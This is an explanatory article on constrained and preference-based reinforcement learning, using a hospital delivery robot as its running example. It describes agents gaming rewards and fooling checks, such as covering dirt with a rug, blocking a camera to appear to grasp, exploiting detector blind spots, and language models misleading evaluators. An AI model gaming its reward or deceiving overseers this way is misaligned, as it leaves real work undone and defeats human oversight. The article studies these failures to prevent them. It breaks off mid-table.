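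The residual method also needs fewer training steps. Cao and colleagues trained policies in simulation to pick up a block and carry it to a target, then ran them on a real arm. After 600,000 training steps, the residual method succeeded in 85 percent of attempts and PEBBLE in none. The gap was smaller on a simpler pushing task, where the residual method reached 95 percent and PEBBLE 90 percent by 800,000 steps. The labels for these tests again came from the true reward. At 50 labels every 5,000 steps, a run of 800,000 steps requires 8,000 labels.

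Five volunteers replaced the scripted judge in one experiment, in which a simulated arm opened a window. They made 400 comparisons in total, and the residual method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward above the animation. Cao and colleagues intended this number only as a rough guide, but it gave the volunteers information beyond the clips that nurses would not have.

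### Replacing people with a language model

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the AI model GPT-4o to judge clips from a text description of their movements and, separately, from selected images. It repeats each judgement several times with the clips in different orders, then combines the answers according to their confidence and consistency. The language model also generates example behaviour for the early comparisons, and makes small changes to good clips that worsen them, which helps the reward model learn which steps mattered.

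On eight simulated tasks, PRIMT was competitive with an agent whose scripted judge used the true reward, and did better on two of them. That agent had none of PRIMT's extra examples, so the comparison tests the whole method and doesn't show that a language model judges better than the true reward does.

PRIMT spends money on computing instead of labour. Wang and colleagues spent 94 percent less when they used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, but performance fell by 16 to 26 percent. That trade-off may be worthwhile for stacking cubes, but if a robot were learning how to behave in a hospital corridor, somebody would still have to check that the model's judgements agreed with the nurses'.

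If a nurse takes ten seconds to watch two clips and choose, 250 comparisons take about 40 minutes, 5,000 take 14 hours and 8,000 take 22 hours. She would also have to come back every time the program had new clips to show her. SENIOR spread its 250 labels over 25 to 50 sessions. A constraint needs much less of this kind of work, since a developer can draw the stairwell zone once.

### What wrong labels do

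A scripted judge makes errors only when researchers program it to. *B-Pref*, a 2021 benchmark, made tests with deliberate errors common, and Cao and colleagues cite it as evidence that standard preference methods are vulnerable to random and mistaken labels. They repeated these tests on a task in which a simulated arm presses a button.

| Labels | True reward | Standard preference method | Residual method, hand-written starting reward |
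|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly inconsistent | 99.3% | 71.8% | 98.5% |
| 10% wrong | 100% | 16.0% | 98.8% |
| 15% wrong | 100% | 2.3% | 46.0% |

The first row used a different standard method and a shorter training run than the other two, so comparing the rows gives only a rough idea of which kind of error does more harm. When the share of wrong labels rises from 10 to 15 percent, even the residual method's success rate falls by more than half. When its starting reward came from demonstrations instead, it succeeded only 46.5 percent of the time with 10 percent of labels wrong.

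Ni and colleagues also found that performance fell sharply on two tasks when 10 percent of labels were wrong, even though their program chooses pairs that should be easy to judge. Rajaram and colleagues' method tolerated an error rate of 20 percent, so the damage also depends on the method. Real labellers may disagree even more often, as the earlier figure of 25 percent suggests. But disagreement over two nearly equal clips should do less harm than choosing a plainly worse clip, and tests that flip labels at random include many errors of the second kind.

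The hospital could ask three nurses about each pair and go with the majority. If each nurse is wrong 15 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in

$$3\times 0.15^2\times 0.85+0.15^3\approx 6\%$$

of cases. This triples the work, and it does not help when the nurses want different things.

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

SENIOR's 97 percent is the share of attempts in which the arm completed its task, while RCDT's return of 0.59 is a position on a scale between the worst and best recorded episodes, some of which broke the limit. Comparing the two figures therefore can't show that preferences work better.

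The agents also start with different information. A constrained agent receives both the reward and the cost, and the experiment measures how much return it gives up to obey the rule. A preference-trained agent receives neither, so its experiment measures how much it loses by having to infer the reward from comparisons. The door and window tasks have no equivalent of the stairwell, so an arm could score 100 percent even if it knocked over nearby objects while opening the door. The constraint studies leave out the time someone spent writing the cost function and choosing the budget.

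Neither Bai and colleagues nor the three groups that tested preference methods compared the two approaches on the same task. A fair comparison could give two developers the same simulated ward and the same number of working hours and training shifts. The ward would have a true reward and a true cost, both hidden from the developers. One developer would write a cost function and a budget, and the other would collect comparisons from nurses. The researchers could then count each robot's deliveries and entries into the stairwell.

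## How can a constraint be gamed or mis-specified?

The constraint experiments in the last section started with a cost function and a budget that had already been written, but many constraints go wrong while someone is writing them. A robot can stay within every limit and still do something its developer would have forbidden if she had thought of it. Even so, limits have an advantage over penalties because a developer can often choose them without trial and error.

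### Specifying how often something may happen

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Julien Roy and colleagues use constraints to shape the behaviour of video-game characters. In their main test, an agent must reach a goal on a small map. It should look at a marker at least 90 percent of the time, and it should stay out of lava and keep its energy above a minimum at least 99 percent of the time.

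The first attempt to get this behaviour used penalties. Each requirement had seven possible weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and one agent was trained for every combination of weights.

| Requirements | Agents trained | Agents that met them and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Five requirements would have taken 7⁵ = 16,807 training runs.

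They instead give each requirement its own cost, which counts the steps on which the unwanted event happens, as the stairwell cost does. The developer can then write "in lava on at most 1 percent of steps" as a limit, and Lagrange multipliers adjust the weights during training. To require an event instead of forbidding it, she counts the steps on which it does not happen.

Roy and colleagues added limits on speed and on time spent off the ground, bringing the total to five. When they imposed one limit at a time, the agents met it and still did the task. With all five at once, the agent succeeded only after a change to the method, which I describe below in the discussion of tight limits. After up to 50 million steps of training, a similar agent met four limits in a much larger world with uneven ground and buildings.

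The comparison with penalties is not quite fair, because each agent in the search over weights trained for 3 million steps, while the agent with five limits trained for 10 million. A finer search might also have found weights that worked. But each new requirement multiplies the number of weight combinations by seven, while a developer using constraints only has to choose one more percentage.

### When the cost signal is a proxy

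In a summary of the work for Ubisoft, Roy and colleagues write that such costs are usually easy to program. They assume only that the developer can detect the behaviour, which isn't always possible. For example, their cost for looking at the marker depends on whether the marker is inside a fixed cone in front of the agent. If the marker stayed inside the cone, an agent could swing its view around and still meet the limit.

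The hospital's constraint similarly limits the time that a detector records in the stairwell zone. If the detector misses 30 percent of those steps at random, a robot with 25 recorded steps has spent about 36 there. The developer can correct for random misses by lowering the budget. A blind spot is worse, because training steers the robot towards it. If the detector never notices the robot close to the left-hand wall, the robot can travel along that wall all day and make the extra deliveries without adding to its recorded steps.

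Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* how a small error in a safety check can grow in this way. They study language-model programs that generate several answers, reject those that fail a learned safety check, and return the highest-scoring answer that remains. They call the result *safety hacking* when that answer passes the check but breaks the true rule.

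The same calculation works for a robot that chooses among N random routes. Suppose a share ε of all routes are unsafe ones that the detector passes, and each of these is faster than any safe route. The robot picks an unsafe route whenever it finds at least one, which has probability

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

With ε = 1 percent, the chance that the search finds at least one of the detector's mistakes is 63 percent for 100 routes and 99 percent for 500, even though the detector is equally accurate in both cases. If the fastest routes were all safe, searching longer would make the robot safer instead. The researchers also prove that keeping the choice close to a typical accepted answer limits how much the search can amplify the errors, although it cannot remove unsafe answers that have already passed the check.

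*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues more generally that a constraint's guarantee depends on the quantity it controls. For example, a developer who caps the number of training updates does not directly limit how far the agent's behaviour can drift. The paper adds that removing access can stop an exploit more directly than discouraging it, since an agent that cannot read the stored answers to a test cannot copy them. For the hospital, that would mean locking the stairwell door, which works even if the detector has a blind spot.

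### Events that nobody listed

A constraint covers only what its author thought of. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discusses a robot that has to move a box across a room and may knock over a vase on the way. A designer who anticipates this can penalise knocking over the vase, but that penalty does not stop the robot from knocking over a lamp. She wants the robot to respect common-sense limits in general. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) calls these unstated requirements implicit safety constraints, and includes a puzzle with a pushable box to test whether an agent avoids changes it cannot undo.

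The omissions are hardest to notice when the side effects they allow don't interfere with the task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) explains that such side effects are typically difficult to identify at design time. If the hospital robot scrapes a wall on its way to a ward, it still delivers the sample, so a test that counts deliveries will not reveal the damage. Even if the robot's camera records the scratch, neither the reward nor the cost penalizes it.

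*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that blocking an action can work better than imposing a large penalty, but it also requires people to understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes. The danger is easy to recognize when a robot is at the top of a staircase, but harder when it parks in front of a fire door, because the harm depends on a fire that may start an hour later.

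Developers often add to the list of forbidden events after each failure. Dharna and colleagues describe similar fixes to a reward, for agents trained to fight battles in StarCraft II. The researchers rewarded damage to enemy units, including their shields. Some enemy units could regenerate their shields, so the agents let them recover and then damaged them again, instead of destroying the units. After the researchers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the simulator. A list of forbidden events has the same weakness as this reward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) predicts that the problem will get worse, because more capable systems will be better at finding gaps.

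*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests replacing the list with a general rule that gives the robot a limited budget of impact, perhaps measured against what would have happened if it had stood still. The work on future tasks also replaces the list with a general rule, but it adds a reward for keeping future tasks possible, which takes more computation. A general rule might well protect both the vase and the lamp. However, carrying a sample to another ward is also an impact, so someone still has to decide which changes matter.

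### The budget as an allowance

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises reward within the limit, so the robot has no incentive to stay further below it than necessary. In the earlier example with two shortcuts, the robot uses all 25 steps of its budget, although the last 15 gain only one delivery each. If the developer chose 25 as the most she could tolerate on a bad day, she will be surprised to see the robot use all 25 steps every day. Because the budget limits an average, the robot could also use it up in a few terrible shifts.

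The Ubisoft summary gives the example of an agent that jumps too much. Roy and colleagues write that limiting jumps to 10 percent of steps allows the agent to jump when it absolutely needs to. But the constraint counts all jumps alike, so an agent that needs to jump on 3 percent of steps can jump for no reason on another 7 percent.

One method in *IR³* (2026), which tries to remove reward hacking from language models, splits a learned reward into a clean part and a part that comes from exploits. It then caps the exploit part, typically at 10 to 20 percent of its original level. When exploitation is below the cap, the multiplier that enforces the cap relaxes, so the trained model could keep up to a fifth of its original hacking and still satisfy the constraint.

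One remedy is to combine the budget with a small penalty for each step in the zone. If the penalty equals the reward for 2 deliveries, the robot still uses the shortcut that gains 3, but not the one that gains 1. It then spends 10 steps in the zone and makes 130 deliveries, instead of 25 steps and 145 deliveries. The budget still caps time in the zone on days when blocked corridors make its shortcuts more valuable. Tyre wear doesn't need a penalty, because the hospital bought the tyres to use them.

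### Hacking the reward within the limits

A constraint excludes some policies but doesn't change the reward, so if the reward is a poor proxy, the best remaining policy can still be a hack. The hospital robot that carries one parcel back and forth between neighbouring wards never enters the stairwell, so it satisfies the constraint. Ubisoft's agent for the fighting game For Honor unexpectedly learned to exploit a weakness in its opponent's program by running away and ambushing the opponent, and a limit on jumping would not have prevented this.

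According to *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), the theory of Skalse, Howe and colleagues shows that developers cannot prevent reward hacking without restricting the set of policies or controlling the optimisation. A constraint restricts the set of policies, but it helps only if the policies that hack the reward have a high cost.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) tests agents on a 10-by-10 grid with a goal worth 10 and three traps. Each trap appears to be worth 4 but is harmful according to a hidden true reward. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard unconstrained agent entered traps about 4,290 times, while an agent trained with Constrained Policy Optimization, the trust-region method described earlier, entered them about 4,301 times.

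One would expect this result if the cost did not count trap visits, but the paper doesn't state the constrained agent's cost or budget. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well a relevant constraint works. The paper also reports 274 trap visits for Singha's own method in one comparison and 10 in another, which is hard to reconcile because both figures cover the last 100 episodes on a grid of the same size. The parcel example is probably a better reason to believe that hacking can continue within the limits.

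### Limits so tight that nothing happens

At first, with all five limits in force, the video-game agent learned to obey them all but never reached the goal. It settled into a trivial routine that was hard to leave without breaking a limit.

The way the method weighs its objectives helps to explain this. Roy and colleagues scale the multipliers so that they and the weight on the reward, λ₀, add up to one:

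$$\lambda_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0}+\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \lambda_0=1-\sum_k\lambda_k.$$

The number $z_k$ rises while the agent breaks limit k, and $a_0$ sets the starting weight of the reward. If $a_0$ is 0 and all five values of z are 0, the reward has a weight of 1/6. If all five rise to 3, the reward's weight falls to about 0.01, and the agent gains almost nothing by moving towards the goal.

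The scaling kept training stable in another test, in which the agent was told never to touch the ground. This was impossible, and a feasible limit replaced it after 7.5 million steps. Without scaling, the multiplier kept growing and learning collapsed.

To get the agent moving, they added a sixth requirement, success, which meant reaching the goal in at least 99 percent of episodes. The weight on the reward then became the larger of λ₀ and the multiplier for success. If all six values of z are 3, that weight is about 0.17 instead of 0.01. The agent now reached the goal and met the other five limits.

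So the original limits were compatible with the task, and training had got stuck. A developer who sees an idle robot should check whether training has got stuck before she loosens a safety limit. If the rules do forbid all useful behaviour, as a ban on touching the floor would, adding a success requirement only gives the robot another rule it cannot satisfy.

### When the ward differs from the simulator

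Developers set and test a limit under particular conditions. Roy and colleagues say they consider only environments whose conditions stay the same, so their results don't show what happens when those conditions change.

Suppose the hospital robot spends 250 steps in the stairwell zone whenever both corridors are blocked, and never enters it otherwise. In the simulator, both corridors are blocked in 2 percent of shifts, so the average cost is 5 per shift. During building work, they are blocked in 20 percent of shifts, and the average rises to 50, twice the budget, even though the policy, cost function and budget haven't changed. A state-wise rule has the same weakness, as the earlier wet-floor example showed.

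The robot may also be unable to observe the conditions that make an action harmful. If noise near a door does harm only when a patient is asleep behind it, and the robot cannot tell whether anyone is asleep, it can avoid the harm only by being quiet near every door.

Even when the environment stays the same, the agent's estimate of future cost may be wrong. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key reason agents violate constraints during training.

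Choosing between uncertain estimates can cause this. For example, two routes each have a true cost of 20, and a robot's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 15 or 25. If the robot takes the route with the lower estimate, that estimate is 15 in three cases out of four and averages 17.5. With a budget of 18, the robot's average estimated cost is within the limit, but its true cost is over it. Gao and colleagues add an extra cost near places that have proved risky before, and report that this greatly reduces violations with similar performance.

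### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a world small enough to measure exactly how far an agent games its reward, and to prove what a constraint would achieve. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which contain dirt and one a disposal bin. In each of 40 steps, the robot can move, vacuum or cover the dirt in its cell with a rug. Vacuuming picks up a unit of dirt, or drops it if the robot is at the bin, and the robot can carry only one unit at a time.

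The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. The count starts at 20 and can reach 24, since the sensor never counts the bin. The true reward is 1 for each unit of dirt that reaches the bin. Covering dirt raises the sensor's count by 1 in a single action. Picking dirt up also raises it by 1, but taking it to the bin adds nothing.

Osei first tested two hand-written policies on 20 layouts, then trained two agents on one of the possible layouts.

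| Policy | Final sensor count | Units delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, covers the dirt | 24.0 | 0 |
| Hand-written, delivers the dirt | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| Trained on the sensor alone | 23 | 0 |
| Trained with a penalty for known exploits | 23 | 2 |

The agent trained only on the sensor covered two units of dirt and delivered none, although nobody had shown it how to cheat. Osei gave the other agent a cost of 1 each time it covered dirt, plus 1 if it was still carrying dirt at the last step. Its training reward was the change in the sensor's count, minus twice the cost, plus a bonus that guided it towards dirt and then towards the bin. This agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four units.

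The cost has an elegant property. By the end of the episode, each unit of dirt has contributed to the totals in one of these ways:

| What happened to the unit | Gain in sensor count | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delivered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picked up but not delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the gain in the sensor count equals the true reward plus the cost. Adding up the four units gives

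$$\text{proxy}=\text{true}+\text{cost},$$

where "proxy" is the total gain in the sensor's count. The cost therefore measures exactly how much of the gain is fake, even though the robot never receives the true reward. If a program keeps the cost at or below K in every episode, then

$$\text{true}\ge\text{proxy}-K.$$

With K = 1, for example, a robot that raises the count by 3 must have delivered at least two units. The bound holds in every episode, unlike the earlier limits on averages. But it does not guarantee that the robot cleans anything, because a robot that stands still has totals of zero and also satisfies it.

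### How much does the cleaning experiment prove?

The reported totals are not entirely consistent. Both trained agents finished at 23 on the same layout, so both must have gained 3, but Osei gives a gain of 3 for the penalised agent and only 2 for the other. The agent that covered two units was most likely also carrying a third at the end, in which case its gain and cost should both be 3, though the identity holds either way.

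Osei also writes that the penalised agent's final policy abandoned no dirt. However, the policy covered nothing and its total cost was 1, so it must have ended the episode with one unit, the fourth, undelivered and still on the floor.

The fixed weight of 2 makes this a penalty rather than a constraint with a budget. Osei presents penalising the cost as equivalent to penalising the gap between proxy and true reward, which is correct for undiscounted totals. But training discounts later rewards (γ = 0.95), so if the robot picks up dirt n steps before the end and never delivers it, the penalty counts as only 2 × 0.95ⁿ at pickup. This is less than 1 if n is at least 14, so picking up dirt early and keeping it still scores better than leaving it on the floor. The robot also can't tell when the last step is coming, because its inputs don't include a clock. The penalty against covering dirt applies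 immediately, so it avoids both problems.

It is also unclear how much the penalty achieved by itself. Half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, ordinary experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the unpenalised agent, so the penalty was evidently not enough without them. Osei does not report an agent trained with demonstrations but no penalty, which would have shown whether the penalty was needed. The penalised agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and neither agent faced a new layout.

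Osei proved the bound for a version with a strict cap on cost but did not run that version. The suggested methods are to block further exploits or stop the episode once the cost reaches K. Neither fully enforces the cap, because a robot that has used up its K covers could still be carrying dirt at the end, which would bring the cost to K + 1. For K of at least 1, the program could allow only K − 1 covers, since the robot can carry at most one unit. For K = 0, it would have to forbid covering and also forbid picking up dirt when too few steps remain to reach the bin. This again keeps the robot within a viable set, here defined by remaining time instead of stopping distance.

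The more serious limitation is that Osei wrote the cost to target known exploits. The identity is exact because the robot has no other way to fool the sensor in this grid. If the robot could also push dirt into a gap under the wall, each unit it pushed there would raise the sensor's count without adding to the true reward or the cost. If it hid all four units this way, its cost would be zero, and the bound would wrongly imply that it had delivered all four.

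## How can a learned preference be gamed or mis-specified?

People judging the cleaning robot from photographs of the floor would probably have approved when it covered dirt with the rug, because covered dirt looks the same as removed dirt. Human comparisons spare the developer from writing a formula for good behaviour, but they are still a proxy, since a judge can only compare what she sees. The reward model and training algorithm that use her choices can each add errors, even if she records every preference correctly.

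### What the judge cannot see

The best-known case comes from the project in which Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human choices. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the robot instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Dharna and colleagues explain that the judges saw the scene from a single viewpoint. The researchers fixed the problem without changing the learning method, by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

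Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this kind of failure mathematically. They assume that the judge forms a belief about what happened in each clip and compares the returns she expects under that belief. If o(σ) is what she sees of a stretch of behaviour σ, and B(σ′ | o(σ)) is the probability she gives to σ′ having happened, then σ looks to her as if it has a return of

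$$G_{\text{obs}}(\sigma)=\sum_{\sigma'}B(\sigma'\mid o(\sigma))\,G(\sigma').$$

Suppose a pillar hides part of a hospital corridor from the camera. The robot can pass slowly in full view, for a true return of 6, or go quickly behind the pillar. The hidden route returns 10 if the robot gets through cleanly and −6 if it scrapes a parked trolley. It scrapes the trolley half the time, so the hidden route's true return averages 2.

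The nurse only sees the robot disappear and come out early. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it scraped something, she values the hidden route at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.4. A policy trained on her choices will go behind the pillar. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*: a policy looks better to the judge than the truly best policy, and the judge overestimates it more. The definition does not require any intent by the robot.

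Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. Suppose the staff move the trolley, so the hidden route is always worth 10, but the nurse now thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a scrape. She values the route at only 5.2, so the robot learns to take the slow one, giving up 4 units of return to let her see that nothing went wrong. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*.

They prove that at least one of these happens whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. The proof is short. Let $\bar E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the judge overestimates a policy's behaviour, and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Then

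$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi),$$

where $J_{\text{obs}}$ is the return that she thinks she sees. For the hidden route with the trolley in place, this is 2 + 7.2 − 0.8 = 8.4. The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the truly best one but a lower J, so it must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate or both.

The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same behaviour always looks the same to the judge. It also covers some methods that fit a policy to people's choices without a separate reward model, because the error is already in the choices. Lang and colleagues cite recent experiments in which language models learned to mislead evaluators who had limited information or time.

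A nurse who knew that the robot scraped the trolley half the time would correctly value the hidden route at 2, even without seeing behind the pillar. Showing the nurses the robot's collision record would therefore help. But the record would have to describe the policy they are judging, which changes during training.

The developer could also correct the reward model for what the nurses believe. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages or print long logs. In each of four settings, the standard method settled on an action worse than the best one available. When the corrected method was given an exact model of how the simulated judge formed her beliefs, it found the best action in three of the four. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck.

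They expected some failures because even a perfect model of the judge can leave the reward undetermined. The nurse's choices reveal that the hidden route looks like 8.4 to her, so the returns for a clean pass and a scrape, x and y, satisfy

$$0.9x+0.1y=8.4.$$

The true values, 10 and −6, fit this equation, but so do 8 and 12, which would make scraping the trolley the better outcome. More comparisons of the same kind cannot show which pair is correct. Adding a second camera could, and would probably be cheaper than modelling what each nurse believes about the space behind a pillar.

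### When the reward model learns the wrong cue

Even when a judge sees everything, the learning program is told only which option the judge chose and has to infer why. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how often this inference is wrong on three simulated robot tasks. A program with access to the true reward labelled 52,326 pairs of trajectories for each task. The researchers fitted a reward model to these labels, checked it on pairs it had not seen, and trained a policy on its scores.

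| Task | New pairs predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These poor policies scored higher under the learned rewards than the policies trained on the true reward did. On the reaching task, they averaged 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policies trained on the true reward. The reinforcement learning algorithm had therefore optimized the learned reward successfully, and the poor behavior came from errors in that reward.

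The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, states with high speeds had slightly higher rewards, and the reward model had learned this weak correlation. The arm spun far faster than anything in the data, so even a small weight on speed produced a large score.

For the feeding robot, let x be the signed distance in centimetres from the mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward falls as |x| grows, but the reward model had learned something closer to −x.

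| Spoon position x | Score from true distance, −\|x\| | Score from signed distance, −x |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −30 | −30 |
| 10 | −10 | −10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −20 | −20 | 20 |

Nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the patient from the front, where the columns agree. A robot that maximises the last column moves the spoon past the patient's face and behind their head.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error *reward confusion*. It also describes a related failure in a video game where the coin to collect is always on the right. Agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin, even though the reward for the coin is correct. Checking the reward model would not reveal that problem. In the experiments by Tien and colleagues, by contrast, the reward itself was wrong.

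An obvious fix is to remove the inputs that should not matter. This greatly improved performance on the reaching task, where the developer can leave out the joint angles and speeds. It didn't help with feeding, because the model needed the input it had learned to use incorrectly.

Removing too much information from the reward model's input is also dangerous. In a separate test, the feeding robot succeeded in 97.3 percent of attempts when the reward model received all the relevant information, but only 4.0 percent when it could not observe the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time with the same restricted view, so that view contained enough information to do the task but not enough to learn the reward.

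On the itching task, more data, a larger reward model, perfect labels and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched the itch. Adding that input required someone to define the event, which is much the same work as writing a cost function.

### Asking people for their reasons

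Suppose every clip of the hospital robot giving way comes from the wide main corridor, and every clip of it squeezing past comes from a narrow side corridor. A reward of 2 for giving way and a reward of 2 for being in a wide corridor both predict that nurses will choose the first kind of clip 88 percent of the time. If training settles on the second reward, the robot will stay in wide corridors and get the same reward there whether or not it gives way.

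We could separate the two explanations by asking the nurse to compare a robot giving way in the narrow corridor with one squeezing past in the wide corridor, or by asking her why she chose as she did. Tien and colleagues suggest asking people which features are irrelevant. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, the robot manipulation study mentioned earlier, adds people's reasons to their choices. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that an ordinary comparison forces people to combine several kinds of judgement into one label. In a long task, this can make it hard to choose and make the meaning of the choice ambiguous.

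Reasons should help most when the reward model relies on something the person would never mention, such as corridor width. They seem less likely to fix the feeding robot. A person who explains that "the spoon got closer to the mouth" names the same feature that the reward model misused, and is unlikely to add that going behind the head doesn't count. To correct that kind of error, the developer needs clips of the spoon behind the head.

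Tien and colleagues also show that a high accuracy score doesn't guarantee a good reward model. In their tests with imperfect labels, some reward models that correctly predicted 99.5 percent of held-out choices led to worse behaviour than models that predicted 98.5 percent. As in the stairwell example, new clips from the same source showed little of what the trained robot would do. Showing the judges clips of the finished policy, and checking whether they agree with the high scores the reward model gives it, would be more useful.

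### When training leaves the data behind

As the stairwell example showed, if the learned reward is too high for a place the recorded robot rarely visited, the new robot can end up going there most often. This usually doesn't happen immediately. Early in training, the learned reward and the true reward often rise together. Later, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

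In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, fitted smaller reward models to its labels, and then optimised against the smaller ones. When a program picked the best of several answers, the large model's score roughly followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d).$$

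Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls to zero at d = 10. A developer who sees only the smaller model's score cannot tell from it that the true score has started to fall.

Collecting more comparisons during training can correct the reward model as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong without new comparisons, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. A judge who saw such a rally could have corrected the reward model's score for it.

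If no more comparisons are available, the developer can keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. The usual method first trains a policy $\pi_b$ to imitate the recordings, then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\alpha\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b).$$

This is a penalty, so a large enough learned reward can outweigh it. Suppose that at a junction the recorded robot drove straight 999 times out of 1,000 and turned towards the stairs once, but the reward model wrongly scores the turn 10 points higher than driving straight. If this is the only decision and α is 1, the best policy multiplies the recorded odds of turning by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the robot turns towards the stairs 96 percent of the time.

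The penalty can also be hacked. When Tien and colleagues penalised their agents for leaving the training data, performance got even worse. They had to estimate the penalty with another learned model, which gave the agents a second set of errors to exploit.

### Restricting the robot to familiar actions

Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, replace the penalty with a limit. Their method, PRC, allows an action only if the imitation policy would take it with at least some minimum probability p:

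$$\mathcal A'(s)=\{a:\pi_b(a\mid s)\ge p\}.$$

With p at 1 percent, the robot at the junction can't turn towards the stairs, whatever score the reward model gives that turn. For continuous actions such as steering, the program instead predicts what the recorded robot would have done and lets the new policy change each part of that action by at most a fixed amount r.

Xu and colleagues tested PRC on nine sets of recordings from three simulated walking and running robots. The next table shows the average scores over the nine sets, on a scale where a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

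| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitating the recordings | 48.8 |
| Learned reward, no restriction | 57.9 |
| Learned reward with a Kullback–Leibler penalty | 58.9 |
| Learned reward with a standard algorithm for recorded data | 65.3 |
| PRC | 74.4 |
| True reward with the same standard algorithm | 81.2 |

The penalty added only one point on average, while the limit added more than 16. The learned and true rewards tended to move together during training with PRC, but in several cases with the penalty or no restriction, one rose while the other fell.

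A hospital could expect worse results than these. A program with access to the true reward labelled a million pairs for each set of recordings. Each score also comes from the best policy at any point in training, which a developer without the true reward couldn't identify. Reporting only the best policy hides any later decline, so it probably raises PRC's score less than the scores of methods that over-optimise.

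The limit also prevents the robot from learning a better action that nobody recorded. If the recorded robot never swerved by more than 10 degrees and r is 5 degrees, the new robot can't swerve by 25 degrees to avoid a child. On one set of recordings, PRC scored 47.0, while training on the true reward scored 76.7. The penalty did slightly better than PRC on that set and on one other, both from the same one-legged robot. A larger r gives the robot more freedom but also allows more actions that the reward model can't score reliably.

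PRC excludes unfamiliar actions, which are not always the dangerous ones. It also doesn't limit where the robot ends up. Suppose the imitation policy drives straight ahead and the new policy may turn 2 degrees further at each step. After 45 of these turns, each small and familiar, the robot has turned 90 degrees and could be facing the stairs. PRC also allows the robot to drive close to the stairs if the recorded robot often did.

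Singha proposes a softer method that reduces the reward wherever several value estimates disagree or human labels vary. This assumes that disagreement is larger where the reward is more wrong. That is plausible where data is scarce, but several models fitted to the same feeding clips could all reward putting the spoon behind the patient's head. The tests used simulated labellers, so they don't show how well disagreement between real people identifies errors.

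### Can an imperfect reward be safe to optimise?

All of these repairs try to keep the policy where the learned reward is reliable. It would be better to have a reward that is imperfect but harmless, so that raising it never lowers the true return. Skalse and colleagues define two rewards as *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

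Two reward functions are *unhackable* if no move from one policy to another improves the return under one and worsens it under the other.

This example shows three ways for the hospital robot to meet people in a corridor. In the last row, the robot picks one of two policies at random at the start of each shift.

| Policy | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezes past | 0 | 0 |
| Slows down but keeps going | 1 | 6 |
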